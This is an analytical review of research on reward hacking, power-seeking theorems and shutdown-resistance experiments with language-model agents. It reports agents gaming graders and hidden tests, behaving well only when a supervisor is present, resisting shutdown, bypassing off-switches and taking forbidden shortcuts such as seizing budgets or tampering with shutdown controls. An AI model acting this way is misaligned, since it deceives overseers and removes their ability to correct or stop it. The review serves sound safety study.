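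In the game Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of an eight-cell track with arrows in four cells. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow cell in the right direction adds 3. A full lap therefore earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 in eight moves. Stepping back and forth over one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 in two moves, which is the same reward per move. All the trained models settled on stepping back and forth, and the larger ones received an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training on the game and received an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48.

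Çağatan and Zhao say the trained models failed because they explored poorly, finding a rewarding move at once and never trying a lap. That may be what happened, but more exploration would not have guaranteed a better result, because the observed reward hardly favours laps.

In Absent Supervisor, a more revealing game, a shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden cell. The observed reward deducts 30 points for crossing only if a supervisor is present, as one is in half of the episodes. The hidden score deducts 30 points for crossing whether or not a supervisor is present. Two of the three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were about 40 and 25.

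The observed and hidden measures differ by 15 for both models, which is the gap produced by an agent that always takes the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. But the larger model earned 15 more on both measures, roughly what an agent would gain by taking the long way round whenever the supervisor is present. These averages suggest that the smaller model ignored the supervisor, while the larger one learned to obey only under supervision. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap, so the reward produced the gap.

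Çağatan and Zhao also report that four larger models exploited rewards without any training on the games. This claim is weaker because the prompts didn't describe the objective or the reward. In Absent Supervisor, those models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they seem more likely to have been unaware of the rule than to have been trying to exploit it. Telling one model to complete laps in Boat Race raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

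Commercial models exploit rewards in more varied ways. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. On tests designed to provoke such behaviour, the two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found in four controlled environments that models can learn shortcuts, such as changing an exposed score, while their ordinary performance stays the same or improves, so a developer who watched only that performance would miss the problem.

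An exploit doesn't show why an agent carried it out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their test was scored, and less to want to steal the answers. An agent that seeks reward has a reason to study the scoring, but so does an agent trying to work out what an unclear task requires.

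### MONA

Some exploits take several steps, each of which looks harmless. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a remedy in 2025 called MONA, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the action at step t credit for all the reward that follows:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate reward, rₜ, and for an overseer's approval of that action. The overseer approves actions that seem useful for the future, but doesn't wait to see how they turn out. The reward from a later exploit therefore never reinforces the earlier action that made it possible.

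One experiment with MONA used a gridworld where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes for extra reward. The agent learned to block the camera when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with MONA.

The researchers also tested MONA on language models, in two tasks with only two steps each. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Ordinary training encouraged it to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and passing them later had no effect on how the model learned to write tests. In the other task, which involved loan decisions, the model could hide information in its first output and use it in its second.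 MONA prevented the exploit in both tasks.

The two sets of results agree because MONA changes which rewards count toward each action, and that works the same way in a table of values and in a transformer. But the gridworld tested longer plans only on a simple agent, and the language-model tasks tested only the shortest possible plans. Neither tested a language model over the hundreds of steps that a coding agent may take.

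A language model also learns from its pretraining data, so it might block a camera without ever having received a reward for doing so. MONA would not have strengthened that behaviour, but it might not have removed it either.

MONA also depends on the overseer's judgement. In Boat Race, after the agent has crossed an arrow, going on and going back both give a reward of −1, and either move leaves it one step from an arrow. The immediate rewards are the same for laps and for the exploit, so only an overseer who approves of going on would favour laps. The method can't teach a good long-term strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value, and it doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step.

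### Why goals are hard to read off behaviour

An agent can score well on a safety test because it misunderstands the environment. One of the 2017 gridworlds tests whether an agent avoids a cell where it may be switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it walked into that cell. Its reasoning shows that it mistook the cell for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it had picked the item up. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model accepted interruption.

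Failures are ambiguous too, because an agent may have a goal but lack information about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate a missing goal from missing information in their gridworld study. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, recorded before the model began to reason. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. They then computed the best moves on the reconstructed map.

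On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves were correct on its own reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. The figure ranged from 88.4% on fairly open grids to 37.4% in mazes. Some agreement will occur by chance. A maze usually allows only one right move, so a wrong move picked at random from the other three would be correct on a mistaken map up to a third of the time. The evidence for their conclusion is therefore much stronger on open grids than in mazes.

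Luo's experiment with the same model seems to show the opposite, since a probe there often found the right values when the model chose badly. But Luo's grid had only 25 cells and the model encoded it well, whereas Arghal's grids had up to 225. An agent may use a good map badly on a small grid but follow a poor map on a large one. Arghal's group also tried to change the model's moves by replacing activations, but succeeded only when they replaced them in all layers at once. They have not yet shown that the model uses the map their probe reconstructs.

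Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They mainly criticise a definition that counts a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimises for that goal predicts its behaviour. They consider a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves just like one that is looking for it.

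Rajcic and Søgaard also raise the problem of how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An observer can always add another condition to the goal without contradicting anything the mouse has done. With two mice that respond to each other, each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other wants, and the calculation soon becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system.

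The conclusion is reasonable but less damaging than it sounds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, already uses "motivation" to mean a description that helps predict what an AI will do, without claiming that there is a matching mechanism inside it. Some of these descriptions still predict better than others. "It seeks the coin" and "it goes right" fit CoinRun's training levels equally well, but only the second predicts what the agent does when the coin moves. The difference matters in practice because agents that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises.

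Experiments can distinguish only between goals that somebody has thought of. Langosco's group noticed that their agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin rather than to the right, and ran further tests, which favoured "right". Højmark's group compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Neither design would reveal that a coding agent had learned to pursue a goal nobody had considered, such as keeping its transcripts short.

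## Theorems that predict power-seeking and shutdown avoidance

Researchers who can't list every goal an agent might have learned can instead try to prove something about most of those goals. People with very different plans tend to be better off alive, because a dead person can't carry out any plan. Several researchers have turned this observation into theorems about artificial agents, and others often cite these theorems as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to resist shutdown.

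### Why few goals favour shutdown

The best-known theorem comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), in which Turner, Smith and colleagues study an agent that follows an optimal policy in an MDP with finitely many states. They ask what optimal policies have in common as the reward function varies.

They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. To measure it, they average the value of optimal play over possible reward functions R:

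POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R earns starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does.

Suppose a robot can either shut down or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms. Once off, it stays off. It can't stay in the corridor, but it can stay in any room forever. Each state, including "off", gives a fixed reward per step, and each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. (The reward for "off" represents how good it is, according to the robot's goal, for the world to continue without it.) The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. The corridor has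 a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three, because the robot can choose the best room.

A robot that discounts future reward very little ends up wherever the reward is highest. All four places have the same chance of being the best, so shutdown is optimal in one case out of four. With more discounting, the reward in the corridor also matters, and the probability that shutdown is optimal is 1/2 − γ/4. This is 0.275 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 for a robot that cares only about the next step. With 1,000 rooms and almost no discounting, the probability would be about 0.001.

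### Swapping the rewards

The proof doesn't need random rewards. Take any reward function under which shutdown is best, and swap the reward of "off" with that of a room:

| Reward function | Off | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Shut down |
| Swap off and A | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Go to A |
| Swap off and B | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Go to B |
| Swap off and C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Go to C |

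Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore gives three that favour continuing. No two of the original functions give the same swapped function, because we can tell which swap to undo from which room has the highest reward. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers, 6 favour shutdown and 18 favour continuing.

Throughout, "most reward functions" means most of the ways of assigning any given set of reward values to states. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many of these assignments favor continuing as favor shutting down. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved the stronger result, that three rooms give a ratio of at least three to one in favor of continuing, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Neither result establishes how likely each assignment is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others, and that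 designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

### The symmetry condition

Turner and colleagues describe each option by its visit counts, the discounted number of times the agent will be in each state. The swap works only if exchanging the names of some states turns every set of visit counts available after action B into one available after action A. In that case, A offers at least as many options as B.

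The theorem that covers every discount rate requires the counts to match step by step. The robot doesn't meet this condition, because the corridor delays its arrival by a step. A second theorem does apply to the robot. It covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, for which the delay makes no difference. It concerns only where an agent ends up, and it implies that such an agent tends not to stay forever in any given spot, though it may pass through. An agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so it tends to avoid shutdown entirely.

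Even when these theorems apply, an action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. The first state offers a third place to stay, but going to that state is a detour for an agent that prefers one of the other two places.

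### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability. Suppose that whenever an agent's settings lead it to choose A, n distinct rearrangements of those settings lead it to choose B. Then at least n/(n + 1) of all rearrangements make B at least as likely as A. The settings can be a reward function or any other input that steers the agent's decisions.

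Many ways of choosing meet this condition. With rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, a robot that seeks the lowest reward shuts down in 6 of the 24 assignments. A robot that picks at random among the places worth at least 3 shuts down half the time in 12 assignments and never in the other 12. A robot that picks any destination at random shuts down a quarter of the time in every assignment. All three robots shut down a quarter of the time on average, so the result depends on the number of destinations and hardly at all on the agent's intelligence. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that always shuts down, because that robot isn't retargetable.

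Turner and Tadepalli distinguish pursuing a randomly chosen goal from acting at random, just as driving to a randomly chosen place differs from turning the steering wheel at random. They imagine a moment in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* when only one of five actions keeps the player alive. If changing an agent's settings only changes which action it picks, it will usually pick one of the other four and die. To avoid death under most settings, an agent has to choose actions based on their consequences.

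An agent must be fairly competent before changing its rewards can change its behaviour, which is what makes it retargetable. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the game's first room, so rewards outside the room could not affect its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

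Turner and Tadepalli label part of this argument as speculation because it depends on different training rewards giving agents different goals. Turner had become more cautious about such assumptions by then. In a footnote, they say that they use "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, and they cite Turner's argument that trained agents don't necessarily pursue reward. They also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking agents, and that they don't see how to apply their main theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

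### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) drop the assumption that the agent's goal is the reward used in training. They consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal, and call these the training-compatible goals. For an agent trained on CoinRun, these goals include both touching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

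The agent then enters a new situation, in which it can shut down or continue but can't return to any state from training. Swapping the rewards of states that training never visited doesn't change which behaviour was optimal in training, so the swapped reward function is also training-compatible. The counting argument therefore applies within the set of training-compatible goals. If the agent can reach n suitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour continuing.

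A state is suitable if the agent can return to it often enough for the discounted number of visits to exceed 1. The threshold is 1 because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once in this version. A robot that reaches a room on its second step and stays there makes γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits, which is more than 1 if γ is above 0.5. All three rooms are then suitable, so the share is again three quarters.

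The proof also assumes that no reward is negative, and the conclusion can reverse if rewards can be negative. Suppose the agent has learned to give every state a negative reward. It receives one penalty for shutting down but a penalty at every step, forever, for staying in a room. With little enough discounting, shutdown is therefore best whatever the sizes of the penalties. A coding agent trained with a penalty for each extra step might be closer to this case.

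Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, pursues it optimally in the new situation, and is equally likely to have any training-compatible goal. The last assumption is the hardest to accept because it treats the agent's values in new situations as unrelated to those in familiar ones, even though a neural network uses the same weights in both. When Langosco's group moved the coin, their agents kept running to the end of the level as they had in training, as one would expect if old preferences extend to new states.

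### An assistant that shares its user's payoff

In all of these results, the agent may have a goal that people don't share. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot whose goal is to satisfy its user's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the user decide whether to switch it off. If the user knows whether the action is good and decides accordingly, the robot loses nothing by waiting, and its uncertainty gives it a reason not to disable the switch.

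*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) keeps the shared payoff but lets each side see different things. The assistant can then do best by avoiding the switch. Suppose an assistant wants to install an update on a website. Only the assistant sees the test results, and only the user sees how busy the site is. The four combinations are equally likely, and not installing the update is worth 0:

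| | Site quiet | Site busy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | +10 | +4 |
| Tests unclear | +2 | −10 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, a user with a busy site expects −3 from the update and refuses it, so their average payoff is (10 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3. If the assistant installs the update without asking when the tests passed, and waits only when they were unclear, the average rises to (10 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 4. Bypassing the switch raises the payoff because it keeps the user from blocking a good update.

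If the assistant can report the test results, waiting is also worth 4. Language-model agents can easily write such a report, which makes the example look less worrying. But the user in the game can believe the report because they know that the assistant shares their interests, and the user of a real agent can't be sure of that. If the agent bypasses the user, they may not be able to tell from its behaviour alone whether it was trying to help or had another aim.

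### How strong a conclusion the theorems support

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't establish what the argument for catastrophic risk requires, which is that many agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The claim that power would be useful to most agents is much weaker. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

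One of his objections is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. They mainly explain why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous system, and don't show that the system would want to disempower anyone in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. This is a fair objection to the catastrophe argument, but it matters less to someone overseeing a coding agent, for whom resistance to shutdown is a problem in itself.

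His second objection imagines that the designers replace the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a group of ten connected states that the robot can't leave and in which it harmlessly counts sheep. By the same counting, the robot now goes to Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to steer agents into harmless states. It is much more plausible that the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike. In that case the count was a poor guide from the start, since it depends on how finely someone divided up the states, and this is a serious problem for anyone who uses it as a forecast.

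Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values instead.

The robot example shows how much this depends on training. If each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, the odds against shutdown are three to one. If training makes "off" three times as likely as any given room to have the highest reward, the odds are even. With 1,000 rooms, training would have to favour "off" by a factor of 1,000 for even odds, and by 99,000 for a 99% chance of shutdown. Training could produce factors this large. An untrained language model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly one in tens of thousands, and a trained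 one often gives it nearly 1. The count is therefore informative mainly when training has little influence on the choice, as Krakovna and Kramar assume.

Thorstad is less convincing on language models. He argues that their understanding of morality protects them from the crude mistakes that simple agents make, and reports that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested, for instance, did not work noticeably harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

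### A narrower claim about power

Tarsney (2025) defends a more precise version of the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He replaces the MDP with a decision tree, in which choices and chance events lead to final outcomes. An agent's options are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. He then considers an expected-utility maximiser with random utilities, which favour no outcome in advance, could take any values, and are not all equal.

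If one choice leaves open every option that another does, plus others, this agent is more likely to take it. If the choice extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that stays on can often do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it. The argument compares sets of options without counting states, so adding Dreamland can't reverse its conclusion, though it may leave the two choices unranked.

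Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney shows that counting options gives much weaker results in such cases. In one of his examples, an agent can take a first branch, a lottery that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or a second branch, where it chooses between two lotteries with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second branch contains the first lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus one extra lottery. The agent still takes the first branch whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which is half the time, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second branch more likely to be chosen.

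He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of all such agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any single outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. If the agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, the first choice has an expected value of 1 and the second 5/6. If it values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, the first has an expected value of 1/3 and the second 1/2. So whether the power to prevent an outcome is greater than the power to promote one depends on the agent's goals.

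Tarsney concludes that the theory is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance at near-total control, which would help with almost any goal. It is less useful for agents among others of similar strength, for whom seeking power is risky and requires sacrifices. An ordinary coding agent that receives a shutdown request is much closer to the second case. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems have anything like random goals.

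Philosophers disagree even about whether an agent with randomly selected desires would choose to promote its own survival. According to Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, Dmitri Gallow puts the odds at no better than even. Clark tries to avoid the dispute by making no assumption about how goals are distributed, arguing instead that for any goal that takes time to achieve, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely. This is hard to deny for an agent that is sure of its goal and its competence. An agent that thinks its overseers might be correcting a mistake has a reason to accept shutdown, and Clark excludes such agents from the argument. Clark also concedes that the argument shows an incentive to avoid shutdown but not how strong it is.

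### Whether language-model agents meet the premises

Language-model agents are not near-optimal, as Luo's grid experiment showed, so the original theorem doesn't cover them, but the version for retargetable agents might. A new prompt can redirect a coding agent from fixing a bug to writing documentation, so its behaviour depends on the outcome someone asks for. Whether its response to shutdown also depends on its task is less clear. An agent trained to stop on request, whatever it is doing, resembles the robot that always shuts down. But if training has made stopping only one preference among several, a sufficiently important task might outweigh it.

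In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli could still say that agents were not dangerous because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stop their designers from shutting them down. That argument is much weaker now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

The premise that goals are spread evenly over rearrangements almost certainly fails for language models, because their training favours some goals over others. The models learn from text about people who stop work when told to and from stories about machines that refuse, and developers then train them to follow instructions. How strongly this training favours accepting shutdown is unknown, and it can't be worked out from the theorems because they leave out the process that produces the goals.

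Whether the environment has the required symmetry depends on what counts as a state. If each transcript is a state, no state ever recurs, so the agent has no state to stay in and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't apply. Treating finished transcripts as outcomes avoids this problem, since an agent that continues can produce far more transcripts than one that stops at once. But an agent that writes a 20-word farewell before it stops can also produce an enormous number of transcripts. This is the same problem as in Dreamland, and the count now depends on whether the program lets the agent write a message before stopping. Treating the files as the state gives the agent states to stay in, but the MDP theorems don't cover files hidden from the agent.

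All theorems that use a reward or utility function assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning it can compare any two outcomes. The forced-choice tests described earlier don't establish this for language models. If an agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, the argument from swapped rewards doesn't apply. Clark points out that the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in a leading proposal for shutdownable agents, deliberately gives the agents incomplete preferences for this reason.

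It is also unknown how far into the future language-model agents care about outcomes. In the robot example, shutdown is optimal half the time for an agent that looks only one step ahead, and a quarter of the time for one that hardly discounts future rewards. Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for what happens within an episode, which gives it a reason to finish a task but no direct reason to care about anything afterwards. An agent that cares only about its present task loses nothing by being shut down once the task is finished. Even a shutdown halfway through may matter little to it if it expects another copy of the model to continue the work. But training could also produce an agent with longer-term goals that happened to do well in its episodes, and Clark calls it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss.

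## What language models do when shutdown or extra power is at stake

Turner and colleagues, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, expected that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." If this carries over, a language model in the middle of a task should resist shutdown when it can. Seeing a model resist would confirm the theorem's conclusion, but not that its reasoning applies. If the reasoning also applies, resistance across many goals should be more common when shutdown removes more options, less common when the agent looks less far ahead, and absent when continuing does nothing for the goal. Testing this requires changing the options, how far ahead the model looks, or the goal, and checking whether resistance changes as predicted.

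Other explanations also predict resistance:

| Explanation | Why the model would resist | What should reduce resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | The task and the shutdown conflict, and nobody has said which comes first | Stating the priority |
| A drive to finish | Training rewarded completed tasks | Letting the model finish first |
| Imitation | The training text contains stories about machines that refuse to be switched off | Changing the training text |
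| Recognition of the test | The model takes the shutdown for part of a puzzle | Making the test look like ordinary work |

The early evidence came from questionnaires, while later experiments gave models a chance to act on their preferences. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased the stated preference for avoiding shutdown.

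### Unfinished maths problems

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known of these experiments. They first reported it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026 as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Thorstad (2026) summarises the design and results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

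In that condition, the prompt did not include a request to accept shutdown. Adding that request reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the request applied even if it interfered with the task, but only 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think this is much evidence about catastrophes. No run could have caused significant harm, and the evidence comes from one study of one task. Most of the resistance that remained when models were asked to comply came from a single model, and clearer wording can remove it. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but in everyday use operators don't always think to say in advance which instructions take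 priority.

The experiment tests only the theorems' conclusion. The prompts varied what the models were told about shutdown, but shutdown always prevented them from doing the remaining problems.

### Whether unclear instructions explain it

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, rebuilt the experiment at Google DeepMind, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under their stricter measure, a model complied only if its very next action was to run the command that triggered the shutdown. A model that looked around before running it counted as a failure.

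With no instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt warned it in advance and told it to comply, the rate was 84%. When the prompt said that shutdown came before all other instructions and explained how to carry it out, the rate was 100%. It stayed at 100% when the prompt added that the operators would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. The two clearest prompts also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. (No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.)

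Gemini's written reasoning suggests a second cause. In 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. If those shares apply to all the failures, the advance warning nearly eliminated failures in which Gemini took the situation at face value, cutting them from about 620 to 18, but reduced the others only from about 310 to 140. One of the researchers compares the setup to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that this is the next puzzle.

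In a control experiment, the shutdown instruction arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, even with the original prompt. This comes close to varying what shutdown removes, since shutdown could no longer prevent the models from doing what the user had asked. Any reason to resist that didn't depend on the task would still have applied. But the change in timing also removed the conflict between the instructions, so unclear instructions or a drive to finish the task could explain the result just as well as the theorems do.

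Schlatter's group had also tried clarifying the prompt, but some resistance to shutdown remained. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran those prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well. They conclude that behaviour here is too sensitive to wording to reveal a mild preference for survival, but they don't rule one out.

### Is a drive to finish a rival explanation?

Readers disagreed about what the post had explained away. One argued that a model that complies may still have seen that avoiding shutdown would help it, but given more weight to the instruction. The reply distinguished a narrow motive, avoiding shutdown in order to do the task the model has just received, from a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. According to the reply, the narrow motive was enough to explain the results.

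Readers disagreed most about whether the source of the goal matters. One side thought that a model that concludes anew in each session that shutdown would hinder its current goal is about as risky as one with a lasting drive. The other side thought that if people can set the goal in each session, they can also require the model to put shutdown first.

The theorems support the first reader's description of the motive, since Turner and Tadepalli's version allows the goal to come from a prompt. The mechanism therefore covers a model that resists because it expects shutdown to prevent it from finishing, but not one that continues out of habit. The theorems don't help with the second point, whether a sentence in the prompt will reliably outweigh the motive.

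### Shortcuts around the rules

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how agents handle extra resources as well as shutdown. Its seven tasks resemble office work on a computer, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget or saving a training run before a cost limit ends it. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or interfering with shutdown controls. Each task also has eight versions, and each of ten models ran every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. A program inspected the computer's final state, so the scores did not depend on the models' own accounts.

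The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The versions differed as follows:

| Version of the task | Shortcut taken (of 210 runs) |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Same as the first, but success is critical | 4 |
| Critical success plus existential framing | 3 |
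| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The difference between 17 and 1 is this study's closest evidence about the mechanism, because only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. It rules out the possibility that models take such steps at random or merely because a scene suggests them. But any agent that works on its task will tend to skip steps that don't help. The theorems make the more distinctive claim that staying on and gaining resources help with *most* goals. This study doesn't test that claim, because each task had one goal and a shortcut designed for it. The agents also had permission to take the shortcut in both versions, so those 17 runs involved no disobedience.

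Blocking the official route had the largest effect, though agents still didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. Raising the stakes had no observed effect. If agents were weighing the task against the rules, they should take the shortcut more often when the task is more important, but with only four cases at the baseline, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases. A review of the 86 runs confirmed that the agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task in 83, and in 69 of those it had opened the relevant policy first. Reminding agents of the policy still reduced the number of shortcuts. When the experimenters repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three most affected tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder and 4 of 18 with one. The models' writing clearly showed that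 they suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, and in ten of those they took no shortcut.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of coding work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) turns recorded agent runs into shutdown tests. A program cuts off a run at some point, inserts a request to stop, and prompts a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or carry on working. It can also check a digital signature that shows whether the request comes from its operator.

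The tests covered seven models and three sources of runs: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with human developers). Each model was tested on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six wordings and ten positions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply most often on the command-line tasks, in 3.6% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the recorded sessions and 0.8% for the software repairs. An open model, Qwen 3.8 27B, had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

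Without the signature check or any mention of a trusted operator, non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. Agents often have good reason to doubt an unverified shutdown request. The experimenters also hid shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, where an agent should ignore them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore uncertainty about who is asking. This is a form of the unclear-instructions explanation that the maths experiments did not address.

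A lack of verification doesn't explain all the non-compliance, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the signature check had confirmed the request. A separate model sorted the reasons that agents gave, and in about a quarter of those on SWE-chat, the agent put the task first. In another 18.5%, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

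Test recognition doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Two outside models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. SWE-chat transcripts with a shutdown request scored 0.79 on average, about the same as a reference set from real use (0.81), while Terminal-Bench transcripts scored 0.98. If models complied because they recognised a test, Terminal-Bench should have produced the most compliance, but it produced the least. But the three sources also differ in their tasks and interfaces, and the ratings don't show what the tested models noticed.

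Biyani and colleagues point out that their method covers only responses to a request that has already arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. The method also covers only goals given to the agent in its context, so it doesn't show what an agent would do for a goal it acquired in training.

### From 2025 to late 2026

A fall from around 90% to a few per cent looks like a dramatic improvement, but it is fairer to start from the 2025 runs that included a plain request to comply:

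| Developer | 2025 model, asked to comply | 2026 model, with signature check | 2026 model, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.3% | 3.7% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 72% | Grok 4.6: 0.4% | 7.3% |
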